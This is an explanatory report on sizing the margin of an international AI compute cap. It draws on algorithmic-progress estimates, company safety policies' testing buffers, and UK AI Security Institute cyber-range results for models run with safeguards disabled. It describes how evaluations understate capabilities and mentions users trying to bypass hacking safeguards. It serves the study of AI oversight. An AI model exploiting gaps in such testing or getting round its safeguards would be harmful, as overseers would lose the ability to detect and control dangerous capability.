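# How large a time buffer an AI compute cap needs for detecting danger and revising the cap

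## How a compute margin becomes a time buffer

A compute cap bans training any AI system with more than a stated amount of computation. During training, a developer feeds a model huge quantities of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The arithmetic this takes is the system's training compute. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and compare totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10^24. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

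An international cap is so far only a proposal. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how one would work. States would prohibit training runs above a threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and let rival states check all of this. People could keep using existing AI systems.

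A regulator can rule on a training run's compute before a dangerous system exists, because the developer can work out the FLOP of a planned run from the size of the model and the amount of data. A limit on capability would address what worries governments more directly, but a system can't be tested until it exists, and by then its owner has a file that anyone with access can copy. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, Barnett notes, and a state may have no way of proving to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Training is also much easier to see than use, since it may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a few chips can run the finished model.

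However, compute is only a loose proxy for capability, and the link weakens every year. Developers find better model designs, training procedures and data, and each improvement lets them reach a given capability with fewer FLOP. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from data. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), a survey by Anson Ho, explains the related idea of effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods improve tenfold, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what 10^25 did before. A cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP, the figure in one draft treaty, would therefore permit more capable systems each year without anyone breaking it.

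### The conversion

The danger level is the amount of training compute at which someone could build an unacceptably dangerous system using the methods available at the time. Nobody knows its value. The margin is how far the cap is below the danger level, in orders of magnitude.

Suppose the danger level today is D, and better methods divide it by g every year. After t years it stands at D / g^t. A fixed cap C stops protecting anyone once the two meet, when C = D / g^t. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

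t = log10(D / C) / log10(g)

The numerator of that fraction is the margin in orders of magnitude, and t is the time buffer it provides. Each order of magnitude therefore adds 1 / log10(g) years to the buffer.

| Yearly factor of algorithmic progress (g) | Orders of magnitude lost per year | How long one order of magnitude lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 0.78 | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 1.30 | 0.8 years |
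| 60 | 1.78 | 0.6 years |

If a cap is set at 10^24 FLOP and danger begins at 10^26, the margin is two orders of magnitude. At 3× a year it lasts a little over four years, and at 60× a year about thirteen months. Because the buffer depends on the logarithm of the rate, a twentyfold difference in the assumed rate changes the buffer by less than a factor of four. That difference still matters, because a process that relies on an annual conference could work within the longer buffer but not the shorter one.

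### Where the yearly rates come from

The 3× figure is the oldest of the four and still the most quoted. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula relating each model's performance to its size, data and date. The compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). The study covers only pre-training, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later tuning that turned chatbots into systems that reason at length before they answer. The 2–6× a year range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also comes from a 2024 study.

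*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6× a year for progress from better methods. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, go out of date within a few years as models reach the top scores, so the team put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one common scale. They then used three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

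The two highest rates come from a different question. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, asked how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median line fell 16× a year, and his weighted average was nearly 60×. His overall judgement was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

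That interval is very wide, and the individual lines vary even more, from 2× to about 30,000× a year. One critic in the comments suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by setting the starting point too high. When Scher removed both, the average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Other objections still stand. Some of the newer models' scores may come from training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer. Even so, the same critic agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress, and their forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13×.

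Experiments at small scale, however, suggest slower algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with older components swapped back in to see how much compute each innovation had saved. Adding estimates from the literature for what they could not test, they estimated a gain of less than 100× for small models over 2012–2023. The earlier 3× rate implies 22,000× for the same years. Most of the gap closes if the gains from two innovations grow with the size of the training run. These are the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Extrapolated to the large budgets of 2023, their total rises to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year.

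Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, found an even lower rate. They paired model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute margin would last about five years. They give several reasons why the true rate should be higher, including that runs this small can't show gains that appear only at larger scales.

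Epoch AI's 2026 survey gives a best guess of 10× a year with post-training included, and an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At 10×, the margin shrinks by one order of magnitude every year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates into one of about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. But he was mainly interested in the cost of running models, which a cap on training does not affect, and he notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

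### Why catch-up is the relevant kind of progress

Much of this disagreement is about which kind of progress to count. Frontier progress is how much further a given compute budget will push the world's best systems, while catch-up progress is how soon a known capability can be reached with much less compute. A cap set below the frontier bans training runs as large as those behind the leading existing models, so for some time afterwards developers under the cap would be working towards capabilities that others have already reached.

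Matching an existing capability with less compute is easier than reaching it first, because developers know the goal is attainable and often roughly how to reach it. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI cites an early case in which distillation kept 97% of the original model's capabilities at 3% of the compute. Scher compares two models from the Chinese Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart, and the later one beat the earlier with an order of magnitude less training compute. That is one hand-picked pair, but it would have used up a cap's margin of one order of magnitude in under eight months.

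*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows the same split in a larger dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, but methods mattered far more below it. The compute needed for one modest benchmark score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and close to 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over roughly two years of data, that is about 6× and 60× a year.

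However, if the danger level is beyond anything anyone has trained, no dangerous model exists to learn from, and the last stretch of progress would happen at the slower frontier rate. Suppose the cap is two orders of magnitude below the largest existing runs and danger begins one order of magnitude above them. With catch-up at 20× a year and frontier progress at 3× a year, the first stretch takes about a year and a half and the second about two years. Using 20× throughout would give 2.3 years instead of 3.6. But to count on the extra time, a regulator has to be confident that today's best models are below the danger level and that catch-up will remain faster than frontier progress.

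A cap might also slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the big gains appear only in big runs, limits on compute make them harder to discover as well as to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that capabilities could stagnate once compute stops growing, but also that researchers limited to small runs might get better at using them. Restrictions on research would help if states could enforce them, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need them. None of these effects has been quantified, so it would be rash to size a margin by assuming they will be large. For a cap below the frontier, 20× is a reasonable planning rate and 60× a reasonable stress test.

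### The six steps of the response time

The buffer has to be at least as long as the response time, the whole delay from the moment a warning could be seen to the moment developers obey a lower cap. It has six steps:

1. Waiting for the next test. A capability that emerges just after testers have finished stays unnoticed until they come back.
2. Testing. Evaluators run the trials and try to draw out the best the system can do, since a weak attempt would understate the danger.
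3. Scientific agreement. Experts, including those from states that would rather not hear it, accept what the result means.
4. Decision. Governments settle on a new number.
5. Entry into force. The new number becomes binding under whatever procedure the treaty lays down.
6. Compliance. Developers stop or shrink their runs, and inspectors confirm it. A lower cap can also bring smaller clusters of chips within reach of a forbidden run, and then inspectors must find and monitor those too.

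The first three steps make up the detection lag and the last three the revision lag. Detection takes months even with good data. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress, their benchmark-stitching method needed two to three months to detect it. In simulations with no change of pace, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A committee that knows this will want to confirm an alarm before it asks governments to act, which will add more months.

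The parties have to start revising the cap before the first sign of real danger, or they will respond too late. They therefore need a warning level, a test result below the danger level that triggers revision. The gap between the two levels has to cover progress during the remaining steps. If methods improve 20× a year and those steps take six months, the warning has to come while the best permitted system is still a factor of 4.5 below the danger level in effective compute.

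### Sizing the margin

Turning the conversion around gives the sizing rule:

margin = log10(g) × response time + allowance for not knowing the danger level

With a response time of six months, the first term is 0.24 orders of magnitude at 3× a year, 0.65 at 20× and 0.89 at 60×. The term is proportional to the response time, so it doubles to 0.48, 1.30 and 1.78 for a full year and is larger still for a process that takes several years. It also depends on g, which is uncertain. Across Epoch AI's interval of 2× to 50× a year, a one-year response needs between 0.3 and 1.7 orders of magnitude.

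The allowance, by contrast, does not shrink when the procedure gets faster. If informed guesses about the danger level range from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP and the parties measure their margin from 10^26, they need an extra order of magnitude in case the true level is 10^25. Even a well-measured danger level would be a kind of average, because models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models by the same developer and after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th, a spread of 1.6 orders of magnitude among models subject to the same cap.

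Progress also comes in jumps. The first reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's survey. A yearly average does not show such a jump, which could use up an order of magnitude of the compute margin between tests. These sources of error overlap, so adding them would overstate the allowance needed. Still, an allowance of much less than one order of magnitude would be hard to justify.

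### What periodic review adds

Many regimes would revise the cap at fixed intervals, which makes it easy to set the margin too small. Suppose states review the cap once a year, and everything from testing to compliance takes six months. A warning sign that appears the day after a review closes must wait a year for the next one, so the response time is eighteen months rather than six. With growth of 6× a year, the first term of the rule is then 1.17 orders of magnitude instead of 0.39. At 20× it is 1.95 instead of 0.65.

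The margin is also widest on the day a new cap takes effect, then shrinks every day until the next cap restores it. To fully restore the margin, each review has to divide the cap by g for every year since the last review. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, three annual reviews would lower the cap to about 5 × 10^21 at 6× a year, or about 10^20 at 20×.

Cuts of that size will be unpopular, and the parties will be tempted to make them smaller. If methods improve sixfold between reviews and the parties divide the cap by only three, they fall behind by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, at every review. Each shortfall reduces the allowance for uncertainty about the danger level. An allowance of one order of magnitude would be gone in a little over three years, with no visible sign of trouble. If methods improved 20× a year, skipping a single annual review would use it up.

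Repeated cuts can't continue forever either. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if progress continues unchecked, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. The cuts needed might become smaller once the cap has fallen from 10^24 FLOP by four or five orders of magnitude, because it would then be much closer to the budgets at which Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress in small-scale experiments. Reviewers would have to re-estimate g at the scale of the current cap each time, since last year's figure would describe larger runs than the ones still allowed.

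## AI companies' rules that matched a safety buffer to the testing interval

AI companies faced a smaller version of this problem in 2023, when several began publishing voluntary rules for testing their own models for dangerous abilities. They too needed a warning level set some way below the danger. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, gave numbers for that distance in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

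Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would count as level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that an AI would need to master to gather resources and survive without human help. Anthropic promised that before training such a model it would have security that hackers and terrorist groups would be unlikely to get through, and that it would pause if the security wasn't ready.

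### How the sixfold buffer worked

Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model reaches level 3, because catching a model at the exact moment it gets there isn't practical. Models come in discrete sizes, Anthropic noted, and a serious evaluation takes time because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it a little further on relevant tasks). Anthropic planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for a 6× buffer, meaning that a model that had only just triggered the tests would need six times as much effective compute to reach level 3. The buffer was larger than the 4× interval so that training could continue during the tests.

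In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one round of testing, and the next round starts only when effective compute has quadrupled. By then the model has almost four times the effective compute needed to reach the trigger, and its effective compute can grow only by another factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 before it reaches level 3. The testers have to finish before then.

If training compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 6× a year, effective compute grows 30× a year. At that pace the full buffer lasts about six months and the remaining factor of 1.5 about six weeks. Under a fixed compute cap only the methods would improve, so the same factors would last longer at most plausible rates:

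| Increase in effective compute | No cap, 30× a year | Fixed cap, methods improve 6× a year | Fixed cap, 20× a year | Fixed cap, 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.4 months | 2.7 months | 1.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 2× | 2.4 months | 4.6 months | 2.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 4× | 4.9 months | 9.3 months | 5.6 months | 4.1 months |
| 6× | 6.3 months | 12 months | 7.2 months | 5.3 months |

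The three-month rule made Anthropic's testing schedule tighter than the fourfold rule alone. At 30× a year, effective compute rises about 2.3-fold in three months, so the three-month rule would require a new test before the fourfold rule did. Testers would then have a little over three months of buffer left instead of six weeks.

Effective compute can grow much faster during a single training run than the yearly average, though. Suppose a 90-day run on a fixed set of chips will end at ten times the effective compute of the last model tested. If compute accumulates evenly, the run passes 4× the tested model's level on day 36 and 6× on day 54, so testers have 18 days between the two. Anthropic committed to testing in the middle of training for this reason, but warned that a half-trained model may not yet show all its eventual capabilities.

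If a test triggered before the security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests and update the policy before continuing. Work on a model close to level 3 would have to wait until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed level 3, staff would lock down access to its weights and senior managers would consider deleting them.

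### Google's and OpenAI's intervals

Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass its early-warning tests before coming within one such interval of a critical level.

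Google's buffer was therefore the same size as its testing interval. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning tests in one round could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time for the testing itself. The word "confident" gave Google some slack, since being sure that a test will trigger by a certain point usually means setting it to trigger earlier. If safeguards were not ready when a test triggered, Google would pause development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise tests.

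OpenAI chose the shortest interval. In its draft Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company planned to run its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. At a growth rate of 30× a year, effective compute doubles about every two and a half months. The breakthrough clause is useful because a new method can raise a model's abilities before anyone has measured how much effective compute the method is worth.

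### What replaced the fixed numbers

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to its policy in the first year. It had finished its latest round of testing three days after the three-month deadline, and it said the extra time had improved the tests. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of many attempts. In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. They had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

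Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six and kept the fourfold trigger. It explained in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the three-month deadlines had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of what further scaling would do, because it thought the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

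For a compute cap, the difficulty of verifying the buffer matters more than the missed deadline. To verify a 6× buffer, testers have to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. A treaty body would need the same kind of prediction to choose its warning level. If a company with full access to its own models couldn't make such predictions reliably, an international body is unlikely to do better, and it would have to allow a larger margin for error.

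In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and come out every three to six months. It also dropped its general promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that this promise had applied whenever the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else.

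Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the interval of three to six months. At 30× a year, effective compute grows 5.5-fold in six months, nearly all of the old buffer. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Effective compute grows only 1.3-fold in 30 days at that rate. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which may be some time after the model went into use, and the policy requires it to publish rather than to stop.

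Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also relies on judgement. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. Alert thresholds must still flag a critical level that a model might reach before the next assessment, but the framework no longer defines the interval between assessments as a multiple of compute or a number of months. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up, which is similar to re-estimating g at each review.

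The same update introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less extreme risks at lower levels of capability. Google applies them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment. They are meant to help spot such risks sooner, according to an April addition to the post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A tracked level could work as an early warning for the critical level above it, but nobody has stated how much effective compute separates the two, so the gap can't be converted into time.

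### A waiting period in place of a buffer

All of these intervals become shorter if AI speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's July policy, a doubling in the rate of progress counts as crossing a major risk threshold when automated research is a plausible cause. A doubling would turn growth of 30× a year into 900× a year, so the sixfold buffer would last about three months and the factor of 1.5 about three weeks. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by November 2026 Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

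That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed setting the time directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei considers stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

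A wait of 60 to 90 days would give testers more time than the six weeks left in the worst case under Anthropic's 2023 rule, and faster progress would not shorten the wait. But the wait starts only once the model exists, and it does nothing to prevent theft of a dangerous model's weights, which was a main reason for stopping training early under the 2023 policy. It also restricts only one use of the model.

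Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for every model that advances the frontier. It calls this an experiment, and the period could grow, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) also reported. Separately, it has postponed pre-training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also gives January as the earliest start.

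Critics think these periods are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the idea but estimated that it would cause little delay, using a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pre-training would cause a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

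Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the effect is so small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their forecasting model came from the same group as Lifland's, so their agreement with him is weak confirmation. All of these figures measure how much later dangerous systems would arrive, not whether testers could finish their work within the wait. A wait that barely changes the arrival date could still be long enough for a quick round of tests. Fourteen days is a third of the six weeks in the worst case of the 2023 rule.

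Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude led to an AI that nobody could stop, the 14-day waits would add a total of 84 days. He also objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors would do the same. He argued that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

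### When one company can revise its own rule

Very few people have to agree before a company can change its own rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can likewise define a pause in its work to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition with everyone else.

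The ability to pause is also why a buffer as small as 6× could be adequate in 2023. Anthropic controlled the training run, so once a test detected danger, the company could stop the run and take as long as it needed to revise the rule. The buffer had to cover little more than the delay before detection. Under a treaty, by contrast, developers could keep training up to the old cap while governments negotiated a lower one.

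But a company can weaken its rule just as quickly. Anthropic doubled its calendar interval after one slightly late round of tests, and it later made most of its commitment to pause depend on competitors' actions. Even the first version allowed the company to loosen the rule substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. Competition also limits how long a company feels able to wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A treaty that bound all of them would remove much of that pressure and make the rule harder to loosen, but it would also make the rule slower to revise.

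Suppose the parties copied Anthropic's fourfold testing interval, methods improved 20× a year, and it took six months to get from the start of testing to compliance with a lower cap. Methods would improve 4.5× in those six months, so the warning level would have to be a factor of 4 × 4.5 = 18 below the danger level in effective compute, or 1.25 orders of magnitude. If those steps took a year, the buffer would have to be a factor of 80, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. Anthropic's buffer was a factor of six, or 0.78 orders of magnitude.

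## How quickly testers noticed the rise in AI hacking ability

The rise in AI hacking ability is a well-dated example of how long detection takes in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI models before and after release, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to work through on its own, recovering when a step fails. In 2026 the institute moved from a weakly defended network to a hardened one, and by December models had beaten both.

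### From the weak network to the hardened one

The Last Ones is a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. The designers planted a route for models to find. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

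Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. That month, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the computers that run industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network rather than on those computers.

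The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a made-up company doing sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

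Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details the limits of these results. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Because of a setup error, the models also started with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, like an attacker who already has a foothold, though they had no login credentials. So the runs can't show whether a model could break in from outside or avoid detection by an alert defender.

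The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. But this is the right way for a treaty body to test, because a cap has to protect against models whose weights someone has stolen or published, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

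### Days of testing and months of waiting

Testing took four days, a small part of the time before the institute published its findings. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. Twelve runs of that length would take about 185 hours one after another, and four days have only 96, so the institute probably ran several at once. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, four days after testing ended, and the institute published its findings two weeks after that.

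GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and its result was made public much longer after launch. In early August, before releasing the model, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the top tier for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model belongs in that tier if, for example, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Almost three months later, the institute published evidence that the model could break into a hardened network.

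Outsiders usually can't tell when a company finished training a model, so the first line of this timeline gives the earliest date each model is known to have existed. The date for Mythos Preview is the least certain here because it comes from a news site, gentic.news, which reported that Anthropic began internal testing in February.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
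| Earliest known date | February 2026 | Early August 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Announcement or release | 7 April | 3 September | 17 November |
| Institute's range results | April, and May for a stronger version | 1 December | 1 December |
| From earliest date to results | About two months, or three for the stronger version | About four months | Three weeks |

All three delays are minimums, since each model must have existed for some time before its earliest known date. They were also measured in a field where the testers were unusually well prepared.

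Governments can learn of a result before the public does. In February 2026 the institute estimated internally that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. It published the new figure in May, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported, and by then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both rates. A three-month delay like this may be harmless when one government is acting alone, but under a treaty every party has to see the evidence before it can agree to a lower cap. Evidence that other states can't inspect will not persuade them quickly, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but chose not to publish it.

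### Who acted, and when

The companies were the first to act because they had the models before anyone else. Anthropic launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra before release to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, when users tried to bypass the safeguards to get hacking help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tightened the safeguards again for GPT-6.2 Astra and added vetting for customers who wanted fuller access.

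Governments mostly gave warnings. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking and defence within months. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) responded to the Zero Energy result on the day that result came out and told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC also advised technical staff to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

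The agency responded the same day, but it had reviewed the test's design and could issue advice without anyone else's consent. It didn't need anyone to stop a training run or a rival state to accept the finding. A treaty body could hardly respond faster and would probably be much slower.

Regulators who waited for real attacks to confirm the test results would have waited much longer. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in late September, five and a half months after the Mythos announcement, software makers were issuing security updates at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Even then, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses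 with tools that gave them no new abilities, and the attacks showed no sign of the most advanced skills the institute had measured.

### How long outside testers get

The institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released to the public a week after the test began. One case can't show what is usual, but new models come out so often that there is little room for a much longer gap between the start of a test and release. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists six successive OpenAI models that the institute's staff evaluated, with release dates between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI therefore released a new model about every six weeks. A tester who took three months over each would always be reporting on a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

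Companies have longer to test their own models than outsiders do. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-6 Astra at least four weeks before it went on sale, and Anthropic apparently had about two months with Mythos Preview before announcing it. But outsiders often don't see the company's evidence until the end of that period. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, including the Critical rating, on the day it released the model.

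The testers needed only four days to get a clear result, but they were using an existing test on a model that passed every time. A failure would have been much harder to interpret in four days, because they would have had to work out whether the model lacked the ability or their methods had failed to reveal it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days for US developers would give testers at least fifteen times as long. A compute cap treaty could set a similar minimum period for models trained close to the limit, though this time would count towards the detection lag.

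### Why testers find abilities late

A model can often do more than its first test suggests, because its score depends on how much computation testers let it use while it works. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the institute, measured this by running up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with token limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On one broad exam of expert knowledge, the team raised the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to five million. The team also let models submit answers repeatedly and summarise earlier work when they ran out of room for more text.

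Bigger budgets raised scores substantially on several of the benchmarks, including the hacking ones. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget understates progress more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and regard the results as a minimum. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. The institute also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

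Added tools can have the same effect. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how an inexpensive addition undid the consultancy's ranking of models by hacking ability. Anyone can add such software after a model's release without training the model further, so inspectors who look for new training could miss it.

Developers can also change a model while keeping its name. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as before, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder noted that partners had received this stronger version. The April result had therefore understated what some users would soon have. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability. A regulator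 who had planned reviews around that trend would have lost about seven months of buffer at once.

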